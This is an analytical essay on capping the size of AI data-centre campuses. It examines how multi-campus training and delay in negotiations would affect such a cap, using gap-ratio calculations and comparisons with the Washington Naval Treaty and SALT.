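The AI industry's best-documented campaign spending is aimed at AI laws in general. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates who favour the industry. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

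None of this is direct evidence of opposition to a size cap. State laws on testing or liability could affect every AI developer, but a cap of 2,000 MW would affect only the few companies planning larger campuses, chiefly Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. A company could support safety testing and oppose a size limit, or the reverse. Still, a network with $100 million could quickly take up a new issue if its donors wanted it to, and the companies with the largest sites wouldn't have to organize opposition from scratch.

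The groups closest to a site usually have narrower aims. Utilities want approval for power plants, local officials want jobs and tax revenue, and landowners want buyers. They would have reason to oppose a cap that stopped a campus near them, but some of their counterparts elsewhere would gain if the company built there instead.

### Who might gain

Owners of existing sites could also profit from a cap. Arthur D. Little argues that companies that secure land and power early gain an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. Its argument isn't about caps, but a cap could make that advantage permanent.

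If governments capped sites at Colossus 2's current 1,246 MW, Microsoft would have to give up about 1,000 MW of its plans in Wisconsin, and Meta about 800 MW at Hyperion. SpaceXAI would have to drop its 6 GW proposal in Arizona, though, so it would gain only if it valued staying level with its rivals more than the chance to overtake them.

A freeze that held every site at its own size on a baseline date would favour existing owners much more than a uniform cap would. A newcomer could not build a campus as large as Colossus 2 or New Carlisle, and would pay more per megawatt if Arthur D. Little's estimate is right. Amazon and Google might also do well under a uniform cap, since they have the money and experience to run many medium-sized campuses.

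Lenders could benefit from a cap too. Hyperion's bondholders worry about what the campus will be worth if Meta leaves. If nobody could build anything larger, a finished campus just below the limit would be easier to rent to someone else. Investors in half-built campuses above the limit would stand to lose, so Blue Owl or BlackRock could gain or lose depending on the cap's level and date.

These possible gains haven't yet produced any visible support. Even Anthropic's proposals for slowing AI don't include a size limit. Owners may expect to gain more from growing than from stopping their competitors.

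## Whether training across several campuses will stop single sites growing

Multi-campus training means training one AI model on chips at several distant sites at once. If it works well enough, four 1 GW campuses could train the same model as one 4 GW campus, which is the best guess for the largest site in January 2030. The largest site might then stop growing even without a treaty, but a cap on site size would do much less to limit what developers can train.

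### Why distance slows training

A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. The simplest way to divide training between campuses is by data. Each campus has a full copy of the model and works on different text:

1. Each campus processes its share of a batch of text, and its chips calculate how every parameter should change.
2. The campuses send each other these proposed changes, called gradients, and average them.
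3. Every campus applies the same average to its copy, so the copies stay identical.
4. The next batch begins.

If any link is slow, all the other chips sit idle until the exchange finishes, as Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

The delay in training across campuses depends much more on bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second, than on distance. Light in a fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a round trip between campuses 1,000 km apart takes 10 milliseconds, while a large batch takes seconds to process. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, each chip has an 800 gigabit-per-second (Gbps) connection to the others, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), but all of those chips would have to share the fibre to another state.

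### A training run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run using 10 GW of facility power. The chips are spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The sites are next to gas plants that each have roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The run trains a 72-trillion-parameter model on 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in 100 days. At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, that takes 1.8 million batches of about 4.8 seconds each.

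If the campuses use 16 bits for each parameter's change and have links of 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) per second, then:

data per exchange = 72 trillion × 16 bits = 1.15 petabits

time per exchange = 1.15 ÷ 6 + 0.024 seconds of travel time ≈ 0.22 seconds

The exchanges would therefore add at most about five days to the 100-day run, and less if chips could start sending results before finishing a batch.

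Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, and would need about 120 pairs of fibres. But Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost only $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres and another $150 billion for the racks of chips.

The next table shows how long the same exchange would take on slower links, ignoring travel time. *GeoPipe* (2025) used the 3.2 terabit-per-second (Tbps) link to test training between data centres 120 km apart.

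| Link between campuses | Time with 16 bits per parameter | Time with 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 Tbps (Epoch AI's design) | 0.2 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 200 Tbps (the MAREA cable) | 6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 3.2 Tbps (the GeoPipe test) | 6 minutes | 90 seconds |
| 10 Gbps (a business internet connection) | 32 hours | 8 hours |

With a link like MAREA, the run could take more than twice as long. With a much slower link, the campuses can't exchange updates after every batch.

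### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a training method that researchers introduced in 2023 to get around this problem. Each campus trains its own copy of the model for many batches without contacting the others. The campuses then calculate:

average change = sum over all campuses of (shared model at the last exchange − campus's copy now) ÷ number of campuses

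The algorithm updates the shared model using this and part of the previous change, which works much better than simply averaging the copies. Every campus then continues from the updated model.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so DiLoCo can produce a worse model than ordinary training. Its inventors found that campuses could go up to 500 batches without an exchange and lose only a little performance, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Later versions send the model in pieces while the chips keep training, and compress each number they send.

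If the campuses in the 23-site example exchanged updates every 100 batches and used 4 bits per parameter, each link would carry 288 terabits every eight minutes, or 600 Gbps. That would easily fit on one pair of fibres instead of 120.

No published run has tested this on a model close to that size. *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026), which relies on simulations, notes that nobody has measured how accurate the exchanged updates must be late in a language model's training. Compressing them too much can do harm. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit updates raised the prediction error of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32%.

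DiLoCo also becomes less efficient as the number of separate groups of chips grows. Epoch AI calculates from earlier experiments that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing used for training. If the same trend holds for other numbers of groups, two campuses would need about 15% more computing than one to train an equally good model, and 23 would need about 80% more. Splitting training across a few large campuses would therefore waste much less computing than splitting it across dozens of small ones.

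Newer results suggest these losses may be smaller than estimated. Douillard, Rush and colleagues split the training of a 9-billion-parameter model across eight groups of chips. It scored 68.0% on text tests and 55.3% on image tests, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for a model trained the ordinary way.

### What developers have done

Microsoft has the best-known network of linked campuses. In November 2025 it announced it had connected its new Fairwater campus in Atlanta to the one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Microsoft says it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the network, which will eventually include more sites. It spread the work across campuses because of where it could get land and power. Russinovich said that developers would need to train across several regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because nobody else had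 reached Microsoft's scale.

The announcement came before the two campuses could have trained anything together. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Wisconsin campus had no working AI chips until April 2026. In June it had about 450,000 H100-equivalents and Atlanta had 740,000, so together they had slightly more than the 1.1 million that Colossus 2 was due to reach by July. In its two accounts of the network, Microsoft doesn't describe a completed training run or say how much efficiency it loses by using both sites.

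Google has done this for longer. It trained its first Gemini model at several data centres, although Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that the number of sites and the distance between them aren't public. It split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four, possibly all on one campus in Ohio. If they were on one campus, a cap would treat them as a single site.

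OpenAI also used many sites to train GPT-4.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

In June 2026 Epoch AI still described linked campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the scale of the largest clusters. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) says that training on tens of thousands of GPUs now spans several data centres. They can both be right, since the largest campuses have several hundred thousand chips. The paper also found that data arriving from a distant site can collide with local traffic and get lost. In simulations, storing this data near its destination cut the time per training step by up to 14%.

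The published runs that exchange updates rarely are much smaller:

| Run | Parameters | Location of the chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s, linked by the internet | 7 minutes of exchange after every 38 minutes of training |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Groups of at least eight Blackwell chips, linked by the internet | Close to Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on most tests |
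| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Eight groups in four US regions | About as fast as in one data centre |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest training run over the internet. Anyone with suitable chips could join or leave. Each group trained for 30 batches, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model's weights, at 2 bits each. It saved the rest to add to later updates, which may be why such heavy compression worked. Compression reduced the data sent to less than 1/146 of its original size.

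The model scored 67.1% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some tests of common sense. Training took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could do in under six minutes at half its peak speed.

Google's 12-billion-parameter run is better evidence for what a large company could do. In its method, Decoupled DiLoCo, a central program combines updates from whichever groups are ready, so one failure doesn't stop the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the regions needed links of only 2–5 Gbps and trained more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronised training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large synchronised run would have reserved far more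 bandwidth.

The method also helps inside a single campus. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, ordinary training did useful work only 58% of the time, even when it could continue without the broken chips. Training in eight independent groups raised that to 88%. Better methods for training across distant sites could therefore also make very large campuses more useful.

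### Whether developers will still want the largest campuses

The main reason to expect the largest site to stop growing is that power is easier to find in several smaller pieces. If an AI company goes bankrupt, a utility can more easily find another customer for a few hundred megawatts than for a larger supply. Epoch AI cites an estimate that existing American grids have room for 76 GW of new data centres if the data centres cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. A developer can also keep adding sites after its first campus has reached the limit of the local grid.

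Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to spread training only when they have no other option. Using several sites requires more permits and skilled workers in more places, and the network between the sites can fail. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works on scattered sites, as well as new methods that need constant communication, which scattered sites would struggle with.

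One obstacle to large campuses, the difficulty of supplying power off-grid, has already proved smaller than expected. When Epoch AI wrote its analysis in 2025, it knew of no planned data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. SpaceXAI passed that level in 2026.

The growing use of reinforcement learning makes it easier to spread training across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and is trained to favour the approaches that succeed. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing, and distant chips can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this with training in one data centre and attempts in another. Normally, each chip in the second data centre waited 7.8 seconds for a new version of the model. When two chips fetched it and passed it to the others, those two waited 2.5 seconds and the rest waited 0.45 seconds.

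Even if training can be split across several campuses, owners won't necessarily build smaller ones. They can fill a 4 GW site with reinforcement learning, experiments and users' requests, even if no single job needs all of it. These uses make a huge site less risky to build, though they don't require one.

Training runs may also outgrow the largest campuses. In late 2025 Epoch AI thought that training at a single site would probably remain the norm until late 2027, because the largest run would still need only about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by then. If the requirement kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach 12.5 million in late 2028, more than twice the capacity of any campus now due by then. Developers would then have to link campuses, but they would still have reason to make each one large, because fewer sites mean fewer links and less lost efficiency.

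Microsoft is already expanding its Wisconsin campus to more than 2 GW while, according to *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, building several identical Fairwater sites elsewhere in the United States. Epoch AI expects clusters above 10 GW to consist of sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

Training across several campuses probably won't stop the largest site from reaching 4 GW. But it makes a site of 8 GW or more less likely, because a company could get the same computing capacity from two or three campuses that are easier to power.

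### What a cap would still limit

If training spreads across several campuses, every site could comply with a cap while the computing power used to train a single model kept growing. Of Epoch AI's 23 sites, the largest would have about 577 MW of IT power and the next largest 520 MW, using Epoch's assumed overhead factor of 1.35. All 23 would comply with a cap of 1,000 MW. Under a cap of 500 MW, the owner would have to remove only 97 MW from the cluster's total of about 7,400 MW.

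The gap ratio would be misleading in this case:

| | Colossus 2 today | The 23 linked sites |
|---|---|---|
| Largest site (IT power) | 1,246 MW | 577 MW |
| Gap ratio with a 500 MW cap | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Computing available for one model (H100-equivalents) | 1.5 million | 9.3 million |

If the 23 sites replaced today's giant campuses, the gap ratio would halve, but the largest cluster would become six times as powerful. The developer could do a training run 100 times larger than the one for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. A government that watched only the largest site might conclude that the problem was shrinking and it was safe to wait.

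An early cap wouldn't solve this by itself, and it would give companies another reason to link their campuses. The network would add less than 1% to construction costs, although the companies would lose some of the savings from building at one site. A cap would still hinder developers who lack the money for fibre or the engineers to run a scattered cluster, but they rarely have the largest sites.

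Negotiators could instead count linked campuses as one site. Inspectors might notice 120 pairs of fibres between two campuses, but training with DiLoCo would be much harder to detect, because the 600 Gbps in the earlier example could pass for a cloud company's ordinary traffic. To enforce the rule, inspectors would need to know which jobs the chips were running, so the cap would no longer be nearly as easy to check from outside.

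If each company's total computing were limited, regulators wouldn't need to work out which sites are linked, but the limit could miss groups of strangers who pool their chips. Each participant in one such group, which trained the model Covenant-72B, needed only eight Blackwell chips, or about 20 H100-equivalents. That is just above the 16 at which MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring, and tens of thousands of times below any proposed facility cap. Epoch AI thinks such networks are unlikely to match the largest developers this decade, since the networks' biggest runs in 2025 used about 1,000 times less computing. They could still train models that rules for large data centres wouldn't cover.

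## How much the gap widens with each year of delay

In early December 2025 the largest known site had about 370,000 H100-equivalents, so a cap of 500,000 per site would not have forced any known site to shrink. A year later Colossus 2 has 1,475,000, nearly three times that cap. Governments could have anticipated this growth, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025, forecast 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026.

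The next year or two of delay could widen the gap by much more or much less than that, depending on when a few very large campuses open, what the cap measures and where it is set, and whether it has to be lowered as training methods improve.

### The gap as a ratio and as an amount

The gap ratio R is the capacity of the largest site, S, divided by the cap, C. The absolute gap is the difference between them. If S grows by a factor g each year and the cap stays fixed, then after a delay of d years:

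gap ratio = (S ÷ C) × g^d

absolute gap = S × g^d − C

If growth continues at its past rate of 3.3 times a year, each month of delay adds about 10% to the ratio. If the cap is set in megawatts, each month adds about 7%, because the record for power doubles only every ten months.

These percentages are the same for any fixed cap, but the absolute gap can grow much faster. Suppose governments wanted a cap of 1.4 million H100-equivalents, just below Colossus 2's present capacity. Colossus 2 would be 1.05 times the cap, and SpaceXAI would have to give up 75,000 H100-equivalents. After another year at the past growth rate, the largest site would be 3.5 times the cap and exceed it by about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, 46 times the original excess.

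The ratio is more useful for judging how a cap would affect training, because it measures how much faster the largest site could finish a run than a site at the limit. It also determines the share of the site that its owner would have to give up, which is 1 − 1/R. That share rises quickly at first and then levels off, from 67% at a ratio of 3 to 89% at 9 and 90% at 10. The absolute gap matters more for the cost, since it determines how many chips the owner has to move and how much building space is left empty. With a cap of 500,000 H100-equivalents, an increase in the ratio from 9 to 10 raises the share by only about one percentage point, but the owner has another 500,000 H100-equivalents to remove.

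If the cap is above the largest site, delay uses up spare room instead of widening a gap:

years until the largest site reaches the cap = log(C ÷ S) ÷ log(g)

If power grows 2.3 times a year, the largest site would reach a 2,000 MW cap about seven months after December 2026. Construction plans suggest a later date of May 2028, when Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would be the first to pass 2,000 MW.

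Errors in measuring today's sites matter less than they might seem to, because the largest site grows so quickly. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is off by up to a factor of 1.3, the true ratio for a cap of 500,000 is between 2.3 and 3.8. That range is wide, but at the past growth rate the largest site grows by a factor of 1.3 in less than three months.

### A cap of 500,000 H100-equivalents or 500 MW

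The formula assumes smooth growth, but the size of the largest site rises in jumps. The next table applies two illustrative caps to the largest site at each date. Figures after December 2026 are the latest projections for sites that companies are already building.

| Date | Largest site by computing (H100-equivalents) | Gap ratio, 500,000 cap | Largest site by IT power (MW) | Gap ratio, 500 MW cap |
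|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 470,000 | 0.9 | 626 | 1.3 |
| July 2026 | 1,112,000 | 2.2 | 946 | 1.9 |
| December 2026 | 1,475,000 | 3.0 | 1,246 | 2.5 |
| July 2027 | 1,824,000 | 3.6 | 1,531 | 3.1 |
| January 2028 | 2,251,000 | 4.5 | 1,531 | 3.1 |
| July 2028 | 4,528,000 | 9.1 | 2,263 | 4.5 |
| January 2029 | 5,104,000 | 10.2 | 2,263 | 4.5 |
| January 2030 | 5,240,000 | 10.5 | 2,263 | 4.5 |

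A year of delay can therefore widen the gap a great deal or hardly at all. For the computing cap, the ratio would rise 2.5-fold between July 2027 and July 2028, but by only 3% between January 2029 and January 2030. The second figure is low partly because nobody can list sites that companies haven't started yet.

The jump in early 2028 is also sharper in the table than it will be in practice. Epoch AI assumes that nine buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin will start up on the same day in May 2028, about two years after Microsoft began grading the land. Microsoft will more likely open them one at a time, so the ratio would start climbing earlier and take longer to double.

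Smaller jumps have already happened. On 27 October 2026, Stargate Abilene had 509,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, so a cap of 500,000 would have required Oracle to give up less than 2% of the campus's capacity. By 1 November it had 1,019,000, and its capital cost had risen from $15.9 billion to $31.2 billion. The first half of that increase was a revision to the estimate, but the jump still shows how little warning negotiators might get.

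Projections can also fall. In June, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion campus to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which would have made the ratio for that date 7.4. The ratio is now 4.5 because Hyperion has been delayed. Epoch AI now expects it to open with 2.8 million at the end of 2028, once two gas-fired plants beside it are ready. The largest site in January 2028 should instead be the QTS campus in Iowa, which Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* projects at 2.25 million.

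That campus shows why the cap's unit matters. At the end of October, analysts cut its projected computing capacity by 39%, from 3.67 million H100-equivalents, because they now expect it to use a mixture of Nvidia's Rubin chips and older ones. The buildings and the projected power of 1,133 MW didn't change. The site's projected size therefore fell from 7.3 to 4.5 times a cap of 500,000 H100-equivalents, but stayed at 2.3 times a cap of 500 MW.

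The computing ratio and the power ratio are fairly close today, but by July 2028 the computing ratio would be twice the power ratio. A delay therefore adds less to the gap if governments choose a cap in megawatts. The delay is no less dangerous, though, because the site has the same chips whichever unit negotiators use.

### Three scenarios for January 2030

The table covers three possibilities, based on the earlier range of 2 to 8 GW and best guess of 4 GW, and adds the past trend for comparison.

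- Flat growth: companies finish the campuses they are already building, and nobody builds a larger one.
- Slowed growth: the largest site reaches 4 GW and 12 million H100-equivalents.
- Fast growth: it reaches 8 GW and 25 million H100-equivalents.

| Scenario | Gap ratio, 500,000 cap | Average yearly growth in computing | Gap ratio, 500 MW cap | Average yearly growth in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
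| Flat | 10 | 1.5 times | 4.5 | 1.2 times |
| Slowed | 24 | 2.0 times | 8 | 1.5 times |
| Fast | 50 | 2.5 times | 16 | 1.8 times |
| Past trend continues | 116 | 3.3 times | 32 | 2.3 times |

The fast scenario is demanding because it needs a campus 60% larger than Meta's Hyperion will be, six years before Meta plans to finish Hyperion. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives Hyperion's eventual size as 5 GW of IT capacity, which would make the ratio 10 for a cap of 500 MW. Meta doesn't plan to reach that size until 2036.

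Delay widens the gap least in the flat scenario, but the computing ratio still more than triples. About four-fifths of that increase would come by July 2028, from buildings whose construction has already begun. A slowdown in new projects would therefore do little to limit how much the gap widens over the next 18 months. It would mainly help governments that have already waited until 2028 and are thinking of waiting longer.

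Waiting to see whether growth slows before agreeing to a cap is a problem, because much of the harm from the delay would already be done by the time satellite images showed a lasting slowdown.

For a cap of 2,000 MW, the same delay seems to matter much less. The ratio in January 2030 would be 1.1 with flat growth, 2 with slowed growth and 4 with fast growth. Governments that want a loose cap can wait longer than those that want a strict one, unless they expect growth to stay fast.

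### Sites, capacity and money above the cap

The gap ratio covers only one site. If the largest site stayed the same size while 20 others caught up with it, the ratio wouldn't change, but a cap would be far harder to carry out. Three other measures pick this up:

- The number of sites above the cap.
- The total excess, which is the sum of (site capacity − cap) over those sites.
- The capital cost of the excess, which is each site's cost multiplied by the share of its capacity that is above the cap.

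The figures in the next table are calculated from Epoch AI's site data, including the September version republished by Globaia (2026). All the counts and totals are minimums, because the database covers only about half of the world's AI computing.

| | 500,000 cap, December 2026 | 500,000 cap, start of 2029 | 500 MW cap, December 2026 | 500 MW cap, start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap ratio | 3.0 | 10.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
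| Sites above the cap | 8 | 27 | 5 | 14 |
| Total excess | 2.6 million H100-equivalents | 27 million H100-equivalents | 1.9 GW | 9 GW |
| Capital cost of the excess | $87 billion | Over $400 billion | $73 billion | $340 billion |

For the computing cap, the gap ratio for the largest site badly understates what governments would have to undo. In two years that ratio would rise about 3.5-fold, but the total excess across all sites would rise tenfold, because more than three times as many sites would be over the limit and the average one would be over it by three times as much.

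Some of the planned sites will be late or smaller than expected, so some of the 2029 figures may be too high. If a 500 MW cap took effect today and owners could move every chip to smaller campuses, they would leave behind buildings and power equipment that cost roughly $23 billion. If the cap took effect at the start of 2029, that figure would be roughly $108 billion.

The two caps would also affect different sites. Two Google campuses and one in Malaysia have between 500,000 and 640,000 H100-equivalents but less than 500 MW, so only the computing cap would affect them. According to Globaia's data, a campus that the Chinese company VNET is building at Ulanqab will have 700 MW in late 2027 but only 388,000 H100-equivalents, because it uses Huawei's chips, so only the megawatt cap would affect it. The Chinese government might therefore prefer a cap in H100-equivalents, and the longer the talks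 last, the more Chinese sites could exceed a cap in megawatts.

The level of the cap matters more than the unit. At the start of 2029, only Fairwater Wisconsin would exceed a 2,000 MW cap. Its excess 263 MW would have cost about $10 billion to build, around 3% of the excess capital cost under a 500 MW cap.

### When better training methods lower the cap

So far the cap has stayed at one number. But algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, would force governments to keep lowering a cap meant to hold ability constant. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor a each year:

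cap after d years = C ÷ a^d

gap ratio after d years = (S ÷ C) × (g × a)^d

MIRI has used two values of a: 3, from Ho and colleagues, and 60, for catching up with existing models. The higher value is relevant because a constant-ability cap would have to prevent catching up, but it is much less certain.

| Growth of the largest site | Yearly growth in the gap, no algorithmic progress | With a threefold fall each year | With a 60-fold fall each year |
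|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 times | 60 times |
| 2 times a year (slowed) | 2 times | 6 times | 120 times |
| 3.3 times a year (past trend) | 3.3 times | 10 times | 200 times |

Even at the lower estimate, a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents could by December 2027 train a model that would need about 1.5 million today, roughly as many as Colossus 2 has in total. A fixed cap agreed now would therefore let every compliant site match today's largest site within a year.

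Delay causes only part of this growth in the gap. Suppose governments set a limit of 500,000 now and cut it threefold each year. By December 2028 it would be about 56,000. If they wait until then to adopt that lower limit, the largest site will have 5.1 million, or 92 times the limit, compared with 3 times the 500,000 limit today. Of that 31-fold increase, a factor of nine comes from the two yearly cuts, which better methods would have made necessary anyway. The remaining factor of about 3.5 is due to delay, because the largest site keeps growing.

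Delay would leave owners facing one very large reduction instead of several smaller ones they could plan for. It would also give developers two more years to train models on the larger sites, and no later cap could undo that training.

Setting the cap in megawatts wouldn't avoid the problem. Chips become about 40% more efficient each year, so a power cap meant to hold ability constant would have to fall by a factor of 1.4 × 3, or 4.2, each year. A cap of 500 MW would have to drop to about 120 MW after one year.

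A constant-ability cap also wouldn't be limited to large sites for long. If it started at 500,000 H100-equivalents, it would fall to 16, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires monitoring, in a little over nine years at the lower estimate and two and a half years at the higher one. A facility cap can slow the largest training runs for a few years, but I doubt that any government could keep cutting it fast enough to hold ability constant.

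### Caps that move with the sites

Negotiators could write the cap as a rule instead of a fixed number. The table shows the caps that several rules would produce if governments agreed to them now or in July 2028.

| Rule | Cap if agreed in December 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Cap if agreed in July 2028 (H100-equivalents) | Gap ratio at the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 500,000 | 500,000 | 3.0 and 9.1 |
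| Largest site on 1 January 2026 | 470,000 | 470,000 | 3.1 and 9.6 |
| Largest site when agreed | 1,475,000 | 4,528,000 | 1 and 1 |
| Half the largest site when agreed | 738,000 | 2,264,000 | 2 and 2 |
| 500,000, falling threefold a year from December 2026 | 500,000 | 88,000 | 3.0 and 52 |

Setting the cap at the size of the largest existing site is the only rule here that keeps the ratio at 1 however long the talks last. But the cap would triple by July 2028, and the rule would reward whoever built the largest campus before the signing. Under this rule, delay would lead to larger permitted training runs instead of larger cuts.

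If the cap were always set at half the size of the largest site, the largest site would stay at twice the cap. The absolute gap would still triple, from about 740,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and so would the number of chips the owner had to move.

A baseline date in the past removes the incentive to build quickly before the signing, but the gap still widens, and the earlier the date, the more capacity owners have to give up. If the rule held each site to its size on 1 January 2026, SpaceXAI would have to give up about 80% of Colossus 2, which then had only 239 MW. Oracle would lose three-quarters of Abilene, and Microsoft would have to close its Wisconsin campus, which hadn't opened by then.

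A more practical cap might be the size of the largest site on a very recent date, such as 1 December 2026. If governments agreed quickly, nobody would have to shrink a site. If they took until July 2028, the ratio would be about 3, the same as for a cap of 500,000 today. Governments could announce the date before settling anything else, to warn companies and lenders that a later treaty might not protect them if they went ahead with larger campuses.

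## What happened to weapons stocks while past treaties were negotiated

Owners of large campuses who expect a cap have a reason to build faster before it arrives. Governments built weapons faster before some arms treaties for the same reason. In other cases, their stocks grew during the talks because of plans made years earlier. A few treaties still led to deep cuts.

### Battleships and the Washington treaty

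In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large battleships that they would have struggled to pay for. When a naval conference opened in Washington on 12 November, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) if Britain and Japan also gave up ships he named. The US government had already spent $332 million on the 15 American ships still under construction, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), the report of New Zealand's delegate.

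The Associated Press' *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) put the whole proposal at 66 ships and 1.88 million tons. The tonnage includes four British battlecruisers that existed only as plans, but the ship count does not.

The first two columns below come from the lists in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), and the next two come from the treaty.

| Capital ships (thousand tons) | Complete when talks opened | Under construction or ordered | Kept when the treaty took effect | Later ceiling |
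|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 728 | 618 | 501 | 525 |
| British Empire | 1,016 | 172 | 580 | 525 |
| Japan | 460 | 289 | 301 | 315 |

The Washington Naval Treaty talks took less than three months, so the fleets barely changed before the signing in February 1922. The United States, Britain and Japan then gave up roughly a third to two-fifths of their completed tonnage. Most of those ships were old, and Britain had already started scrapping some of them. Giving up unfinished ships was a bigger sacrifice because they would have been among the most powerful afloat. The United States had fifteen under construction, but completed only two as battleships and turned two others into aircraft carriers.

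Hughes succeeded partly because he surprised everyone. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Ernest May writes that the proposal and its instant popularity left the admirals powerless. Admirals had more influence over later negotiations, which made slower progress. The politicians also wanted to save money, and scrapping ships did that, according to the U.S. Navy's history of the treaty.

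The hardest dispute was over a single ship. Hughes had listed Japan's new battleship Mutsu for scrapping as a ship that was merely launched, although the Japanese navy had commissioned it in October. Japan accepted a tonnage ratio of 5:5:3 but refused to give up the Mutsu. Navy General Board, a naval history site, describes how the three chief delegates settled the matter privately in mid-December:

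- Japan kept the Mutsu and gave up an older battleship, the Settsu.
- The United States finished two battleships already under construction and scrapped two older ones.
- Britain, which had nothing comparable under construction, could build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons each and would scrap four older ones.

Because Japan insisted on keeping one ship, the three navies ended up with five more modern battleships than Hughes had proposed. The tonnage ceilings also rose by 5%, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons for the two larger navies and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan. Similarly, if one government insisted on exempting a campus that had just opened from a facility cap, others would probably want to finish campuses of the same size.

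Negotiators did worse with smaller warships. Hughes had proposed limits on their total tonnage, but Britain refused to limit its cruisers and destroyers as long as other countries kept submarines. The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and its guns to 8 inches, but did not limit the number of cruisers. Navies soon built cruisers up to those limits. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) credits the conference with creating the 10,000-ton cruiser. Governments did not agree on limits to total cruiser tonnage until 1930.

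A facility cap with no limit on total capacity could have the same effect. Under a cap of 2,000 MW, a company planning several 1,000 MW campuses might decide to build 2,000 MW campuses instead. According to May, the political scientist Hedley Bull observed in the 1970s that limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines. A cap on single sites might similarly encourage companies to train models across several linked sites.

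### Missile launchers and SALT

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. In May 1972 they signed the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers (silos on land and tubes in submarines) for long-range missiles for five years. The Soviet figures below are rounded American estimates.

| Launchers | Start of talks, 1969 | Signature, 1972 | Limit |
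|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, on land | 1,050 | 1,530 | 1,618 |
| Soviet, in submarines | 200 | 500 | 740, or 950 if older launchers were dismantled |
| American, on land | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| American, in submarines | 656 | 656 | 656, or 710 if older launchers were dismantled |

The Soviet total of working launchers grew by about 60% during the talks, and the limit was about a sixth higher than that because it covered launchers "operational or under construction", according to the account republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Article I, reproduced in *SALT I* (1972), also allowed both sides to start building new land-based launchers until 1 July, five weeks after the signing.

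The talks didn't cause most of this growth. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history dates the Soviet build-up from 1962, seven years before the negotiations began. But because unfinished silos counted towards the limit, the Soviet Union had no reason to stop digging early.

The United States added no launchers during the talks because it was putting more warheads on each missile. These warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), let one missile attack several targets. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the start of the talks by a year from autumn 1968. During that year the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. It then had a lead to protect, and the agreement left MIRVs unlimited. *Salt I*, an evaluation written several years later, views the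 agreements positively overall but considers the failure to ban MIRVs "at a time when that was still possible" part of their main shortcoming.

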